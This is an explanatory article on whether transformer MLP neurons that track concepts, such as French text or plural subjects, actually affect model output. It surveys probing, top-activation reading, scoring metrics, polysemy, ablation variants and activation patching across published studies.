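# Transformer neurons that track a concept without driving it

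## What an MLP neuron does and what it means to drive a concept

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of simple units called MLP neurons. Many neurons respond to something a person can name, such as French text or plural nouns. But a neuron that responds to French is often not what makes the model continue in French. Researchers can test whether it is by changing the neuron's value in a running model and observing the effect on the output.

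In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI, for neurons that separate French from other languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament. They found some that fire almost only on French. They then held one such neuron at zero throughout the text and measured the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts what comes next. In the largest model they tried, with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French rose by 0.2 percent. That is not negligible for one of roughly 524,000 neurons, but it is much smaller than you would expect from watching the neuron fire. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, silencing one French neuron raised the loss by 8 percent.

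### How text moves through a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens don't always match words or concepts. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "Harvard" is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one, and that "social security" is two tokens although it names one thing.

The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position: the running vector from which every layer reads and to which it adds. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, whereas an MLP layer works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write the update in one layer (leaving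 out a rescaling step, layer normalisation) as

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Whatever an MLP neuron adds can therefore affect the output directly, through the final matrix, or indirectly, by changing what later layers add.

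### Reading and writing

Let x be the residual stream vector at one position, after normalisation. Neuron i in an MLP layer computes a single number from it, the activation:

a_i = σ(r_i · x + b_i)

Here r_i is a list of weights as long as x, and the product r_i · x measures how far x points in the direction of r_i. The number b_i shifts the threshold. The function σ leaves large positive inputs more or less alone and flattens large negative ones to about zero. The layer then adds to the stream

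Σ a_i w_i

plus a constant vector. The weights r_i, together with b_i, are the neuron's read weights, and w_i is its write vector. For scale, Pythia 1B, the model that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, took apart, has a stream of 2,048 numbers and 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 MLP layers.

The read weights determine when the neuron fires, and the write vector determines what it adds when it does. Everything we can learn by recording activations over a large body of text, such as whether the neuron fires on French, how reliably, and on what else, is about a_i and therefore about the read weights. It doesn't show what w_i is. Replacing w_i with zeros would leave the neuron's activations on any given text unchanged, so it would still detect French, but it would add nothing.

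The write vector is also fixed, and only its multiplier changes with the input. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of single neurons into "channels" and finds that different inputs activate different channels on the reading side, while all the channels on the writing side contribute whenever the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on both French and something unrelated therefore adds the same mixture of channels in both cases.

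This view of MLP layers comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat r_i as a key that matches patterns in the text, and w_i as a value that the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. (More recent work, such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still starts from the same sum.) They had good evidence that the keys are meaningful. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text and had annotators read the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron.

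The values matched less well. Geva and colleagues passed each write vector through the output matrix to see which token it would favour by itself, then compared that token with the one that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers. From layer 11, agreement climbed to 3.5 percent. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the link is real, but for most neurons the word they promote still could not be predicted from the pattern that activates them. Agreement may be low in early layers because the output matrix is unsuitable for interpreting vectors so far from the output.

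A layer's output also combines the contributions of many neurons. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active. In at least 68 percent of the examples, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

### Gated neurons

Most recent models use a more complicated activation. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a family of MLP layers that multiply two readings of the stream. In the most popular version, SwiGLU, the activation is

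a_i = Swish(g_i · x) × (r_i · x)

where g_i is a second set of read weights, the gate, and Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. The layer's output is still Σ a_i w_i.

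Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that r_i · x can be strongly negative while a neuron's gate is open. The activation is then strongly negative too, and the neuron subtracts its write vector instead of adding it. Someone who knows only that a gated neuron "fires on" a concept therefore doesn't even know the sign of its contribution.

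Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 recent models. When the two directions are roughly the same, the neuron adds more of what it detected, which they call enrichment. When they are opposed, the neuron removes the detected direction from the stream, which they call depletion. One enrichment neuron in the model OLMo-7B fires when the stream already points towards the word "review", and pushes it further that way. A depletion neuron in the same model reads the direction for "again" and generally removes it, though in some contexts it reinforces the word. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tends towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the last few.

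So two neurons that fire on much the same inputs could push the output in opposite directions. The evidence for this comes from weights and a few hand-picked neurons near the output. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation to future work. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Without it, their results describe what the neurons add but not how much the output depends on it.

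### The part played by later layers

A neuron's effect depends on how later layers respond to its output, as well as on its read weights and write vector. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows one neuron in Pythia 70M through snapshots saved during training. The neuron learned early to tell German from English, reaching an F1 score of 0.9 by snapshot 13 and later peaking around 0.97. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4 percent at snapshot 20, but by more than 10 percent in the fully trained model.

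What the neuron detected had changed little in between. Much of the growth came from neurons in later layers that complete common German three-token sequences. Early in training, the model could already predict these sequences without the German neuron, but the later neurons came to depend on it over the rest of training. The German neuron also has a direct effect, because its write vector raises the scores of frequent German tokens.

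It was also unusual, because Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Most of them were good detectors only briefly, before they took on other uses during training, so the finished model contains fewer idle German detectors than the count suggests.

### Why single neurons looked promising

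Mathematically, there is more reason to look for meaning in single MLP neurons than in single coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream, so that every coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones, and adjust all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model computes exactly what it did before, apart from details of normalisation. No individual coordinate is therefore special. Rotating the MLP activations would change the result, because σ acts on each neuron separately. For this reason, researchers call the neurons a privileged basis. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this makes independently meaningful neurons more likely but does not guarantee them.

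In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that suffice for subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject). The sets of MLP neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is computed from the neurons' activations by one matrix multiplication. They suspect the privileged basis is the reason.

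Some studies also use the word "neuron" for coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Yao and colleagues, for example, describe the residual stream of Pythia 1B as having 2,048 "neurons", although the neurons they study are MLP neurons.

Whether a concept should have its own unit is a much older question. On the local view it should, as with the "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. On the distributed view, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues trace this view to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986, and note that Hinton showed in the same year that networks can learn such representations, with single units encoding readable features of the concepts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to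 Language Models Part II*, cite Paul Smolensky and David Rumelhart, from the same period, for the point that one unit often carries information about several concepts. The present-day form of the distributed view is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons.

If a concept is distributed across many neurons, one neuron can track it well while contributing only a small part of the pattern, so removing that neuron leaves most of the pattern intact. When early experimenters disabled units at random, performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, which they called graceful degradation. A tiny effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron does nothing, since a distributed code would produce the same effect.

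### Encoded, used, and three claims about a neuron

Information is encoded in activations if one can read it from them, and it is used if altering it changes the output. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. They adopt three conditions for real representation: an activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. Reading activations tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention, because X causes Y if some change to X alone would change Y.

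Researchers differ on whether a neuron must affect the output to be labeled with a concept. Barez and colleagues would match a neuron to the concept "blue" only if manipulating the neuron also shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, regardless of its downstream effects. A neuron called a "French neuron" in one paper may therefore not meet the definition used in another.

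It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The neuron *tracks* the concept. Its activation is high when the concept is present and low otherwise.
- The neuron *contributes* to behaviour that depends on the concept. Ablating it makes that behaviour measurably worse or, if the neuron was working against it, better.
- The neuron *controls* that behaviour alone. Changing this one activation is enough to switch the output, with the rest of the input left as it was.

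A neuron can track a concept without contributing to the model's output, as most of the German detectors do. It can also contribute without controlling the output, and the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B is a clear example. The model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Yao and colleagues found ten neurons that fire strongly on plural subjects and respond about as weakly to singular subjects as to words that are not nouns. One attention head carries the signal to the end of the phrase, where eight more neurons affect the choice of verb, some promoting the correct form and others opposing it.

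The model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probability, averaged 3.48. Replacing the activations of all 18 neurons and the head with their averages cut it to 0.76, a drop of 78 percent. Replacing them instead with their activations on the sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number pushed the preference to −2.29. A complete switch would be −3.48, so the set achieves 83 percent of the effect of changing the subject itself. The set was partly hand-picked and covers only one route through the model, but along that route it comes close to controlling the verb. These figures are for the 18 neurons and the head together, so they do not show that any one plural detector could turn "is" into "are".

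## How neurons are matched to concepts from their activations

Researchers can start from a neuron and look for what makes it fire, or start from a concept and look for neurons that fire on it. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) calls the first method concept search and the second neuron search. Both use recorded activations without changing the model, so at best they show that a neuron tracks a concept. They can also get the concept wrong. If a neuron labelled "French" tracks something broader or narrower, ablating it may barely change the predictions on French text, even though the model uses the neuron for something else.

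### Starting from a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large body of unlabelled text through the model and collect the passages on which one neuron fires most strongly. Someone then reads the passages and names what they have in common, as Geva's annotators did. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it is too slow for any team of readers to cover a whole network.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4, rather than a person, read the activations of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short description of the neuron. To score a description, a language model used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority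 of descriptions scored poorly.

OpenAI also warned that the descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, not what it does to the output. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and that the neurons they described had little causal effect.

Later, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned model of only 8 billion parameters to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they report that its descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron to have more than one meaning. Its language-model agents sort the passages that activate a neuron most into clusters, describe each cluster separately, and revise the descriptions by checking them against the activations.

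### Starting from a concept

Going the other way requires labelled text, in which someone has marked where the concept is present. The quickest method is to compare averages. For neuron i, the score is

s_i = (average a_i where the concept is present) − (average a_i where it is absent)

The method ranks all the neurons by this score. It is crude, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it worked about as well as methods that need far more computation. They averaged results over more than 100 features and seven models, using the best layer for each. Finding the neuron with the largest difference took 0.3 seconds, and a classifier built on it reached an F1 of 0.832. An optimisation method that searched for the best neuron took 53 seconds and reached 0.831.

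Average precision depends only on the order of the activations. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) used it in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* to search for "expert units". For each unit, they sorted the sentences from highest to lowest by the unit's maximum activation on any token. At each sentence with the concept, they calculated the share of sentences up to that point that had it, then averaged these shares. A unit scores 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. A unit that ranks sentences at random scores roughly the share of sentences that have the concept, so a given score is further above chance when the concept is rarer in the test set.

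Suau and colleagues did this for 1,641 concepts. In RoBERTa-large, the typical concept had seven units, out of 221,184, with an average precision of at least 0.95. The units they counted included MLP neurons, outputs of the attention layers, and outputs of the projections back into the residual stream. In GPT-2 large, the layer that feeds the MLP neurons had experts for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layer, and for more than ten times as many as either projection. This fits the argument that MLP neurons are a privileged basis.

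A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. If it can use all the neurons in a layer, it may succeed by combining thousands that each correlate weakly with the label, and we would learn little about any one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons. Training a k-sparse probe takes activations and labels, and gives a set of k neurons, a weight for each, and an F1 score on text held out from training. With k = 1, the probe is one neuron and a threshold. For larger k, there are too many possible sets to try them all. One shortcut is to train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until k are left.

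The restriction also makes it harder for the probe to memorise the labels or compute the concept on its own. Even so, in the comparison of methods above, a single randomly chosen neuron reached an F1 of 0.573, and eight random neurons reached 0.755, compared with about 0.9 for the eight best. So neurons that nobody would pick out as detectors of a typical concept still carry a good deal of information about it.

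A probe that needs several neurons is also hard to interpret. The concept might be in superposition, or it might be made up of simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" could do well by combining them, though no neuron tracks athletes in general. For "living female soccer player", the model could combine one neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for the sport. Sparse probes can also miss neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe limited to a few neurons may leave one out because it adds nothing new.

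Precision and recall can show that a neuron fits a concept poorly. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires. In Pythia 6.9B, probes for passive verbs and for verbs each found a neuron that didn't match standard grammatical categories. The passive-verb neuron had high recall but low precision, because it fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used as modifiers. The verb neuron fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, which gave it high precision and low recall.

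### Rare concepts

Precision depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 percent of the tokens where a concept is present and on 1 percent of all other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it fires on 950 concept tokens and 10 others, so its precision, the share of its activations that fall on concept tokens, is 99 percent. If the concept accounts for only one token in 1,000 in ordinary text, then in a million tokens the neuron fires on 950 of the 1,000 concept tokens and 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Its precision drops to about 9 percent, and its F1 drops from 0.97 to 0.16.

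The neuron is the same in both cases. To reach even 50 percent precision in the corpus, it would have to fire on fewer than about one in 1,000 of the other tokens.

Some scores don't reveal the problem on any test set. If the neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the difference in means is 0.94 in both the balanced set and the corpus. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scores went down, as they should, when they randomly removed half of a concept's labels or added as many false labels as there were true ones. Only five scores went down reliably in both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (a measure of overlap), and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is what average precision measures.

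The difference in means fell in only 60 percent of cases when labels were missing. If a concept is rare, the tokens that lose their labels join a very large set of negatives and hardly change its average. This matters for polysemantic neurons because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, such a neuron can be thought of as firing on any of several concepts, so naming only one of them is like leaving out labels. A neuron can therefore have a large difference in means for "social security" even if most of its activations are on other phrases.

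Top-activating examples have the opposite weakness. When a concept was judged on those examples alone, adding false labels never lowered its score, because the examples include no text where the concept is present but the neuron is silent. A neuron that fires only on dogs would pass as an "animal" neuron. OpenAI's correlation score partly shares this weakness because its samples contain far too many top activations. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" could still get a high score.

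Even a good score can't make up for unrealistic test data, and F1 on the balanced set above would be 0.97. In the test sets Gurnee and colleagues used, 11 to 50 percent of the examples were positive. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but when they counted its activations in the raw text, less than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron had a coherent meaning, but a broader one than the score suggested.

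### The choice of text

The compound-word experiment shows how misleading a probe can be. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different word. The last two sets rule out neurons that detect only "social" or only "security". For every phrase, they found many single neurons that separated the passages ending in it from the rest almost perfectly.

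On much more varied text, the same neurons fired on a huge range of unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M (written 70M.L1.N111) fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on "Coven" after "International". The probe data could not have shown this because all its negative examples shared a word with the target phrase.

Reading the top examples would not have helped much either. Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those would think it detected a German word fragment. The model does still represent the phrases, since adding up the activations of three neurons of this kind picked out "social security" almost perfectly. But none of the three is a "social security" neuron on its own, so ablating one would be a poor test of whether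 the model uses the phrase.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a unit's top examples can suggest a different concept in each dataset. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons. On questions from Quora, coordinate 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

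Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for activating a coordinate most strongly or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the coordinate sets, compared with 14 percent of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But the patterns didn't carry over between datasets, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the same activation space also looked meaningful 82 percent of the time.

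Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences sit close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction will resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Some directions did have a stable meaning. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given coordinate in 23 to 30 percent of cases within one dataset, but in only 1.9 percent of cases across all four.

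The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we would expect random directions to do as well as coordinates here. MLP neurons are different. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Pythia 1B, the best single neurons predicted compound words better than the best random combinations of neurons. But the apparent meaning of N111, an MLP neuron, also depends on which text one looks at.

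### Neighbouring concepts

A concept nearly always occurs alongside others, and the negative examples determine which of these a probe can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with politicians. If the data consist of people's names, including some politicians' names, a neuron that fires on anything political will score well, although it would also fire on "the Democratic Party". If the data consist of politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that fires on any person's name will score well, because few random tokens are names. To isolate "politician", the negatives would have to include both other people and other political text, and even then the neuron might be responding to a related concept that nobody thought to include.

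They ran into this themselves with neurons that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything connected with the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seems to be a neuron for Canada.

The evidence for the French neurons was stronger, but the first test was not conclusive. The language probes used activations averaged over a whole passage, so a neuron for French nouns would have looked the same as a neuron for French. Looking at each token separately ruled out the nouns-only explanation and showed that the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, but say this is extremely hard to prove because a second meaning could be so rare that no sample contains it.

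Words with several meanings allow a stricter test. For most of their concepts, Suau and colleagues used negative sentences that lacked the key word, so a unit could score well just by detecting the word. For 297 others, the negative sentences contained the same word in a different sense, such as "note" as a reminder and as a musical tone. In GPT-2 large, 15 percent of the easier concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997, while only 3 percent of the harder ones had a unit that reached 0.985. Many units that seem to detect a meaning may therefore only be detecting a word.

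### Shared word forms

The same confusion can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may be responding to the word itself rather than to two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much of the overlap between concepts comes from shared words.

One study took 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. It used them to build four kinds of sentence pair: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. It then compared the MLP activations at the target word in the two sentences of each pair, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations have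 the same proportions.

In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more alike than sharing a meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

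An R of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and an R of 1 means that meaning contributes nothing. In GPT-2, R was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. If the two contributions add up, which is roughly true in the data, the word contributes six to seven times as much as the meaning in the first layer and just under twice as much in the last.

Some of this is expected, because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector. In GPT-2, R is already 0.71 for those starting vectors alone. It is slightly higher in the first layer, which Ait Hou and Hwa interpret as a sign that the MLP layers amplify the effect, but it is below 0.71 in every later layer. That pattern looks more like a signal that comes in with the token and fades as the model computes the meaning.

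They also classified each neuron by how differently it responds to two senses of a word, relative to the spread of its activations. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2 clearly separated the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that fire steadily on one particular word, without using the sense labels. Of these, 67 percent responded about equally to both senses, and only 0.1 percent clearly separated them. So a neuron that appears to detect "bank" reliably will rarely distinguish a lender from a riverside. If the sentences about finance in a probing dataset all contain "bank" and the others don't, the probe could easily identify such a neuron as a "finance" neuron.

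The evidence on what these neurons do is weaker. Probes distinguished the senses with 91 percent accuracy using the sense-selective neurons and 42 percent using the sense-blind ones. Some of that gap comes from the selection itself, because the experimenters had chosen both groups by their response to the senses. On a second set of 20 words, the accuracies were 90 and 84 percent.

Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated 142 neurons at a time in GPT-2 and measured perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. Ablating the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity on that sense by 0.55 and lowered it on the other by 0.10. Ablating the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity on their own sense by 2.62. Ablating sense-blind neurons changed perplexity on either sense by less than 0.2. However, ablating random neurons lowered perplexity on the first sense by 0.64, so the 0.55 increase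 may be little more than noise.

Shared words account for only part of the reported polysemanticity. For words with several senses, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared the word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for this overlap, only about 10 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2 lost that label, which they consider a conservative lower bound. Shared words also can't explain a neuron like N111, which fires on both "prime factors" and a fragment of German.

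## How ablation and patching test whether a neuron is used

Changing a neuron's activation in a running model takes only a few lines of code. The meaning of the result depends largely on the replacement value and on what the experimenter compares the result with.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on every token of French text and 0 on English text, and we want to know whether the model uses it to decide which language to continue in. The task has to depend on the concept. We could write pairs of prompts with the same content in both languages, each stopping just before the word for "and". We also need to express the output as a single number. The usual choice is a difference between two logits (the token scores from the final matrix):

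m = logit("et") − logit("and")

On a French prompt, m should be well above zero. If it isn't, the model can't do the task, so an intervention has nothing to disrupt. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied this check in an experiment on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by keeping only questions the model answered correctly by a margin of at least one logit.

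Next, we run the French prompt again with the neuron's activation set to a different value, such as zero, and recalculate m. The fall in m is the neuron's effect on that prompt, and we average it over many prompts.

We also have to choose which tokens to intervene at. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This can miss neurons that affect the answer through their activity at earlier tokens. For example, silencing the plural detectors in Pythia 1B at the last token would come too late, because they fire on the subject.

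A fall in m might only reflect general damage. Altering random neurons from the same layers in the same way shows how much damage to expect from any intervention of that size. But this comparison is weak, because many neurons are nearly inactive on a given token and setting them to zero changes little. Yavuz therefore added a stricter comparison, using neurons with high activations but a low estimated effect.

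Another control is to test the intervention on a choice between two French words, such as "est" and "sont" ("is" and "are"). If the intervention hurts that choice as much as it hurts the choice of language, the neuron is not specifically involved in choosing the language. Inputs that lack the concept, such as English text, are an uninformative control because our neuron is already at zero on them, so zeroing it has no effect.

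### Choosing the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common ways to ablate a unit and proposes another, optimal ablation. The table shows what each would do to our French neuron in a French prompt, with activation patching for comparison.

| Method | Replacement value | Value for the French neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
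| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | 1.0 if half the inputs are French, 2.0 if all are |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a randomly chosen input | 2.0 or 0, depending on the input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | Depends on the task |
| Activation patching | Its value on one particular other input | 0, from the matching English prompt |

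Mean ablation can make a French neuron look useless if we average its activation over French text only, because the replacement is then the value the neuron already has. Resampling from French text has the same problem. Quirke and colleagues avoided it by fixing their German neuron at its average on English text. The result of mean or resample ablation therefore depends on the reference inputs, and it can only show that the model uses the difference between the neuron's activation on those inputs and on the test inputs.

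According to Li and Janson, replacing an activation can hurt the model through deletion, where the model loses information about the input, or spoofing, where it gets false information. Setting our French neuron to zero on French text falsely indicates English, because zero is the neuron's normal value on English. The model might then treat the text as English, or it might receive contradictory signals from this neuron and the other French detectors, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

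Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the activation with

a* = the constant a that minimises the average difference between the model's predictions with the unit fixed at a and its original predictions

No constant does less damage on average than a*, the one used in optimal ablation. Resampling can't do less damage either, because it amounts to averaging over many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. All these methods delete the same information about the input, so any damage beyond what optimal ablation does must come from spoofing.

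Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP layers, not neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. So nearly 90 percent of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from replacing its output with zero rather than from the loss of information.

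The proportions may be different for MLP neurons. An attention head outputs a vector, which leaves more room to find a harmless constant than the single number a neuron outputs. Finding the best constant also takes a separate optimisation for each unit, which requires a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Swapping in a value from another input

In activation patching, we choose the donor input. We run the English prompt, store the neuron's activation, and insert it at the corresponding place in the French run. Since the two prompts differ only in language, a change in m shows that the difference between the neuron's two values affects the choice of language.

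We can patch in either direction. Inserting the English value into the French run tests whether the model needs the neuron's French value, much as ablation does. Inserting the French value into the English run tests whether that value can push the model towards French when nothing else in the prompt is French, which ablation can't test.

Yavuz used patching to test whether a few neurons could carry a specific answer. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and recorded their activations on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Copying these activations into the two-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here "Simba") to the correct one in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while patching 12 random neurons never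 did.

Yavuz had selected the neurons for their effect on these same questions, so the success rate is less surprising than it sounds. In a second control, the inserted activations came from an unrelated two-step question, and the margin in favour of the correct answer still fell by 85 to 92 percent. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, which doesn't require activations from the matching question. Some real transfer may also occur, because the matching patch raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1.

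A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched neurons are the only ones that could switch the preference. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's original preference was weaker. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below four logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

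### Estimating the effect from the write vector

Testing neurons one at a time is slow. Pythia 6.9B has about 524,000, so each prompt would need that many runs. Estimating every neuron's effect takes only one ordinary run and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training.

Changing a neuron's activation from a to a' adds (a' − a)w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's write vector. Let ∇m be the gradient of m at the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. It is a list of numbers showing how fast m would change with each coordinate of the stream, including any effect through later layers. For small changes,

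change in m ≈ (a' − a)(w · ∇m)

This is the neuron's first-order effect, the simplest kind of attribution score. The read weights affect it only through the activation, and the term w · ∇m accounts for everything that happens after the neuron fires.

Now take two neurons, A and B, that both have an activation of 2.0 on French and 0 elsewhere. No method that relies on activations could tell them apart. Suppose that w · ∇m is 0.8 for A and 0.01 for B. Setting each activation to zero gives

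A: (0 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.6

B: (0 − 2.0) × 0.01 = −0.02

Ablating A lowers m by 1.6 logits, and ablating B lowers it by 0.02. If m started at 1.5, ablating A would change the model's prediction from "et" to "and", but ablating B would not.

Two things could make w · ∇m so small for B. Later layers and the output matrix may hardly respond to the direction in which B writes, or B may raise "et" and "and" by nearly the same amount, which changes the output but cancels out in m. In the second case, a metric that compared "et" with a French noun might show a large effect.

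Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate these possibilities. They study directions in the residual stream, not neurons, but a neuron's write vector is one such direction. Their measure is the total probability, P, of the tokens that express a concept. To first order, they show, a shift in the stream changes P by

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the shift changes the logits, measured as the spread of those changes across the vocabulary, with likely tokens counting for more. Alignment is the correlation between these changes and whether a token belongs to the concept. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is largest when P is one half and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1.

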